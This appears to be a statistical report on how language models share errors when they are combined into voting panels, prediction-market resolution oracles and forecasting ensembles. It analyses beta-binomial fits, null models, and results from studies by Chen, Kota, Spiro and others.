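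Chen's programming results can be used to calculate a beta-binomial prediction, which the comparison itself does not include. With a mean error of 0.55, ρ = 0.27 and 18 language models, the beta-binomial predicts that all of them fail on 4.7% of the problems, or about 3 of the 63. They all failed on 5, and a count of 5 or more would occur about 17% of the time if the prediction were correct. This is a weak test because the models differed widely in accuracy, with the best solving 82.5% of the problems and the average one 45%.

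Chen does not state the mean error on MATH-500, and the beta-binomial prediction depends heavily on it. With ρ = 0.53 and 67 equally accurate models, the predicted probability that every model is wrong is 1.5% at a mean error of 0.24, 3.3% at 0.35 and 5.2% at 0.42. The beta distribution could therefore fit these data very badly or perfectly.

### Why the all-wrong rate is a poor guide to majority failure

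The excess Chen found concerns only items with θ very close to 1, so it provides little evidence about majority failure, which Chen did not try to predict.

An experiment with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, shows how much the two rates can differ. For each of 130 multiple-choice questions, at least one of 52 models was right. Chen then removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers. All 18 were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, or 12.7%.

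Guessing explains much of the difference. If none of the 18 models knew the answer to a four-option question and each guessed at random, all of them would be wrong only 0.6% of the time, because at least one would usually guess correctly. But each model's probability of being wrong, θ, would still be 0.75, so the majority of a large panel would almost always be wrong. Offering options can therefore remove nearly every question that all the models get wrong, while leaving the majority vote almost as unreliable as before.

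The number of questions that every tested model got wrong also depends on how the answers are graded. Five language models graded the free-form answers, and a majority vote among them gave 10 such questions. The number rises to 19 if an answer counts as correct only when all five graders accept it, and falls to 3 if one grader's acceptance is enough.

Faulty questions also raise the rate at which models fail together. Of the five Colombian law questions that every model got wrong, one depended on an official resolution that the prompt did not include, and Manrique and colleagues classify another as ambiguous. Two more had "both" or "none" as the correct answer, and models tend to prefer a specific option. In the programming test, Chen guarded against one such fault by keeping only problems whose accepted solution passed the grader.

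In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much higher rate. For 42.1% of 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment, none of the nine models gave the correct answer. The rate was 35.7% for questions based on clinical guidelines and 66.4% for questions based on published cases. For the published cases, the answer counted as correct was the treatment the doctors had given. As Zhang and colleagues point out, journals prefer to publish unusual cases, so a model that recommended the standard treatment could be marked wrong. A developer should not apply a rate from one benchmark to another kind of question, even for the same models.

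### Does difficulty explain the correlation away?

Every estimate of ρ depends on the mixture of items. Suppose that θ follows Beta(1, 4) on half of a benchmark, and that the other half is so easy that no model ever errs. The mean error is then 0.1, and two models are both wrong on 1/30 of the items, so

ρ = (1/30 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.26.

Including the easy items raises the error correlation, ρ, and halves the rate of majority failure. Without them, ρ would be 0.17 for the same models. Kohli's 1,000 items contain equal numbers from the third on which people agreed most, the middle third and the third on which they agreed least, and the correlation of 0.391 applies to that mixture.

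Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a deeper objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, which is that any claim that models agree too much depends on a *null model*, a specification of how much agreement to expect from models with nothing special in common. They reanalysed data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. With a null model that allowed only for each model's accuracy, pairs of models showed strong excess correlation. When the null model also gave every answer option its own difficulty, the excess shrank substantially, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

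The result also depended on which models were in the data. Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the models' own answers. When they used only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation among them, but it appeared as they added models from other developers. If the data include only similar models, a blind spot they share looks the same as a hard question until other models that answer it correctly are added.

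More data on the existing models cannot fully resolve this. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of shared errors, some hidden variable makes the voters independent once its value is known. For example, the hidden variable could be the complete list of which voters are right and which are wrong on an item. Once that list is known, nothing is left to chance, so no correlation remains. A sufficiently flexible null model can therefore account for any shared error. For this reason, Jo and colleagues want analysts to justify their null model in advance and report how the results change under others.

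Kohli seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that difficulty explains very little. Shuffling each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty reduced the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.060, so most of the original correlation came from something else. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, whereas Jo and colleagues inferred it from the models. Both results can hold if some items are hard for many models but not for people. Toups and colleagues had already argued that difficulty depends on the observer, so they used plain independence as their baseline.

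Predicting the result of a vote requires the total correlation, whatever its cause. A vote on a hard item fails whether the item is hard for every model or the models share a flaw in their training. In the beta-binomial model, all of ρ comes from differences in θ, so subtracting the correlation due to difficulty would leave no correlation and reduce the model to the binomial formula.

A single difficulty for each item accounts for much of the shared error, which, if anything, supports models with one hidden variable. However, in the Hugging Face data, Jo and colleagues found two clusters of models that followed developers and model families more closely than overall accuracy or subject. A single θ per item cannot represent such clusters.

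The cause of shared errors matters to someone who wants to improve a panel, because new models can outvote a flaw that one family shares but not an error that every model makes. Choosing models from different developers may not be enough to get different errors. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93. Chen found correlations of 0.53 within developers and 0.46 across them on the easier benchmarks, and 0.40 and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. Before adding a model, someone building a panel can learn more by testing it on the items that the current majority gets wrong and those it gets right by only one vote.

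## Shared errors on forecasting questions and in settling prediction markets

Traders in a prediction market buy contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, so someone must later decide whether it did. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested whether a panel of language models could make that decision. Language models can also forecast events, but shared error is harder to measure in forecasts because nobody could have known some of the outcomes in advance.

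### Three models settling 1,189 questions

Kota used 1,189 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi exchange markets that closed in May 2025 or later. For each question, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and an OpenAI model read the same packet of up to ten web sources, then each answered yes or no and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. The OpenAI model is GPT-5 nano in the paper's text but GPT-4o in its tables.

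Individually, the models were right on 81.24% to 82.42% of questions. The pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.529, 0.580 and 0.689, the highest being between DeepSeek and Llama. A simple majority vote was right on 82.93% of questions, and a vote weighted by confidence was right on 83.43%, 1.01 percentage points above DeepSeek, the best single model.

Kota calls this gain statistically significant but reports no test of it. The published error rates and overlaps imply that the weighted vote and DeepSeek differed on 36 to 52 questions, and that the vote was right on 12 more of these than DeepSeek. An exact test on these counts gives a p-value between about 0.07 and 0.13. The uncertainty is larger than this test suggests, because 486 of the 703 markets supplied two questions each.

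### Applying the beta-binomial

Kota's accuracy figures for unanimous and split votes also show how many models were wrong on each question. The mean error is 0.180, and the moment formula gives ρ = 0.599. Rounding ρ to 0.6 gives α = 0.12 and β ≈ 0.55. The independent column uses each model's own error rate.

| Models wrong | Independent errors | Beta-binomial | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 656 | 864 | 864 |
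| 1 | 432 | 122 | 122 |
| 2 | 95 | 88 | 89 |
| 3 | 7 | 114 | 114 |
| Majority wrong | 102 (8.6%) | 203 (17.1%) | 203 (17.1%) |

Independence predicts roughly the right number of questions that exactly two of the three models got wrong. The extra majority failures come from questions that all three got wrong. There were 114 of these, compared with the 7 expected under independence.

The beta-binomial model's match to every count within one question is partly luck. It is also a limited test, because with three voters, fixing the mean and the correlation leaves only one number free. Hidden-coin models with these values allow a majority-failure rate anywhere from 12.9% to 20.0%, and the beta distribution gives the observed 17.1%.

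The plateau formula gives a 16.3% probability that the majority is wrong, so adding any number of similar voters would lower that probability by less than one percentage point. This figure depends on the beta assumption. The fit also treats the models as interchangeable, although DeepSeek and Llama were the only two models wrong on 47 questions, and the corresponding counts for the other pairs were 23 and 19.

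These calculations apply only to a simple majority vote. They count how many models are wrong and ignore confidence, so they don't cover confidence-weighted voting, in which one confident model can outweigh two less confident ones that disagree with it. Weighting changed the verdict on eight questions, correcting seven and making one wrong, which lowered the failure rate to 16.57%.

### When all three models agree

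The three models agreed on 978 questions and were wrong on 11.7% of them. The beta-binomial predicts the same figure, while assuming independent errors gives about 1%.

Confidence helped identify which answers were reliable. Kota split the questions at the median of the models' average confidence, 0.91. Unanimous answers above that level covered 47% of all questions and were right 97.87% of the time (12 errors in 563), while unanimous answers below it were right only 75.42% of the time. When the models disagreed, the majority was right on about 57% of questions at either level of confidence. Kota therefore proposes settling only the unanimous, high-confidence questions automatically and sending the rest to people.

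For comparison, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports 98.2% accuracy for answers that people submit to UMA, a system that settles markets on the exchange Polymarket. That figure covers UMA's questions overall, whereas the models reached a similar accuracy only on the half of their own questions where they were most confident. The two sets of questions also come from different exchanges.

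Some of the shared errors came from gaps in the evidence. The actor Glen Powell hosted *Saturday Night Live*, but all three models predicted that he would not, because their ten sources listed other hosts and never mentioned him. On a question about whether the S&P 500 index had reached a certain level, the sources contained only old forecasts, and all three models took the lack of a recorded value as a sign that it had not. A fourth model reading the same sources would probably make the same mistakes, so a second search may help more than another model.

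### Did debate make the models worse?

In a second experiment, each model received the other two models' anonymous answers and reasoning and could then revise its own answer. The final majority was right on only 76.11% of questions. Kota attributes this to models changing correct answers after reading confident but wrong ones.

The revision counts do not support this explanation. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. A net loss of two answers cannot account for a drop of about seven percentage points, so accuracy must already have been low before the models saw each other's answers. Even when all three agreed at the start, they were right on only 80.24% of questions, compared with 88.34% in the first experiment.

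The printed instructions for the opening round differ between the two experiments, which may explain part of the drop, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of debate itself. Another survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), describes a study in which deliberation improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model.

### Why forecast errors correlate so strongly

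Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All the questions had already resolved. With p as the forecast and y as the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no, Spiro defines the error as

e = p − y.

The correlations between pairs of models were 0.822, 0.748 and 0.742, with a mean of 0.77. Some models had probably seen outcomes in their training data, but the mean was still 0.78 after removing the 27% of questions where this seemed likely. Spiro concludes that the three models act as a single noisy oracle.

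The value 0.77 cannot be used as ρ in the beta-binomial. Both errors contain the same y, so they move together even when the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose two forecasters predict fair coin flips, and their forecasts scatter independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcome has variance 0.25 and each forecast has variance 0.01, so the correlation between their errors is

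0.25/(0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96.

Converting each forecast to a yes if it is above 0.5 and a no otherwise gives two independent answers, each wrong half the time, so ρ is 0.

Better forecasters also make correlated errors. Let q be an event's true probability, and suppose each forecaster reports q plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. The correlation between two forecasters' errors, measured against the outcomes, is then U/(U + σ²), where U is the average of q(1 − q). If every q is 0.1 or 0.9 and σ is 0.1, the correlation is 0.09/0.10 = 0.9. Reducing the noise improves the forecasts but raises the correlation.

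Human forecasters can have strongly correlated errors too. Spiro compares the correlation of 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among members of human crowds. But *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) found that averaging many professional forecasts lowers the mean squared error only to about 80% of a single forecaster's for American economic growth, and to about 60% for inflation. If all pairs of forecasters are equally correlated, these limits equal the correlations between their errors, which would be roughly 0.8 for growth and 0.6 for inflation.

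### What averaging the forecasts would gain

Subtracting one model's error from another's cancels the outcome and leaves the difference between their forecasts (e₁ − e₂ = p₁ − p₂). We can therefore use Spiro's summary figures to calculate how far apart the forecasts were. The root-mean-square difference between two models was 0.25 to 0.29 on the probability scale, which is a lot of noise for a single oracle.

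Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an identity that converts such differences into a gain from averaging. The squared error of the average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus their average squared distance from that forecast. The mean squared error of a probability forecast is its *Brier score*, where lower is better. For Spiro's three models, the identity gives

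0.1753 − 0.0257 = 0.1496.

The best single model scored 0.161, so a plain average would have beaten it despite the correlation of 0.77. The average would improve on a typical member by 15%, which matches the effective number of forecasters from the standard formula, 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18. Spiro gives about 1.3, which does not follow from this formula.

Averaging forecasts helps less when they are nearly identical. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), the probabilities that seven models gave for 104 football matches had an average correlation of 0.943. Their average forecast improved on a typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047.

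A less accurate model can therefore be valuable if its forecasts differ from the others'. On 113 Metaculus questions, Aitchison and colleagues searched for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models. Grok 4 ranked third when used alone, but excluding it lowered the best achievable score more than excluding any other model. They chose and scored the combinations on the same questions and gave no confidence intervals, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

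In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared 70 forecasters in 16 groups. They learned the weights for each combination of forecasters from separate data. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest forecaster. Adding more models did not consistently help.

### Turning probabilities into votes

To apply the beta-binomial to forecasts, an analyst must first convert them to yes-or-no answers. Forecasts above 0.5 usually count as yes and those below 0.5 as no, with a fixed rule for exactly 0.5. Comparing these answers with the outcomes gives the table of errors needed to estimate μ and ρ. The analyst needs the individual forecasts for this, because Brier scores and the correlations of e do not determine how often two models were both on the wrong side of 0.5.

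Converting probability forecasts to yes-or-no answers discards how confident each model was. If three models give probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.05 for an event that does not happen, the majority answers yes and is wrong, although the average forecast is 0.36. Forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 also count as equally wrong. A panel that reports an average probability needs a measure such as the Brier score. Majority failure matters only if someone will act on the yes-or-no answer.

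Converting the forecasts doesn't fully remove the effect of the shared outcome either. Suppose every event has a true probability of 0.7, and every forecaster says 0.7. They all answer yes and are wrong on the same 30% of questions. The table then gives μ = 0.3, ρ = 1 and a plateau of 0.3, even though no forecaster misjudged a probability.

### Unpredictable outcomes and shared mistakes

Let q now be the probability of the event given everything the forecasters could have known. Even the best possible answer is wrong with probability min(q, 1 − q). If most of the pool picks the less likely outcome, the probability of being wrong rises by |2q − 1|. The plateau is therefore

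E[min(q, 1 − q)] + E[|2q − 1| × M],

where M is 1 if most of the pool picks the less likely outcome and 0 otherwise. If q is 0.7 on every question and the majority answers yes on 90% of them, the plateau is 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.34. Better forecasters could remove only the 0.04.

The correlation between forecasters' errors does not show how much of the error was avoidable. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) gives an example in which the outcome is the sum of a knowable and an unknowable part, each with variance 1. A forecaster who reports the knowable part has a mean squared error of 1, all of it unavoidable. A forecaster who reports it with the wrong sign has a mean squared error of 5, of which 4 is avoidable. In both cases, the errors of two copies of the same forecaster would have a correlation of 1.

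Since q is unknown for real events, an analyst needs a better forecaster to compare the models with. The Metaculus community scored 0.084 on Spiro's questions, far better than the models, but its members could follow the news while a question was open. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares each model more fairly, using the market's probability at that model's training cutoff. The market still beat every model, which suggests that the models could have avoided some of their error with the information available at the time. On football matches, *LLM-SoccerArena* reports Brier scores of 0.497 for Gemini and 0.498 for the bookmakers, so most of the error there was probably unavoidable.

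Bias is more direct evidence of a shared mistake, because a good forecaster's errors should average out to about zero even when outcomes are unpredictable. All three of Spiro's models overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

### Does the models' bias reach human forecasters?

Spiro also examined 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But forecasts tend to move towards the truth as news arrives. After adjusting for this, the models' estimated influence was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to 0.073. The study had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it doesn't rule out a small influence.

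A final test compared the average bias of humans and models across five subject areas, such as technology and health. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.87 for questions resolved before ChatGPT and −0.28 for later ones. Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training data, but calls the evidence suggestive. With only five subject areas, chance could easily have produced the change (p = 0.92).

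Shared outcomes may also account for part of the 0.87. Spiro lists one model bias for each subject, apparently pooled over both periods, and about three-quarters of the questions come from the earlier period. Human and model biases were therefore calculated largely from the same outcomes. If, by chance, unusually few of the 16 earlier technology events happened, both people and models would appear too optimistic about technology. Calculating the two biases from separate sets of questions would remove this effect.
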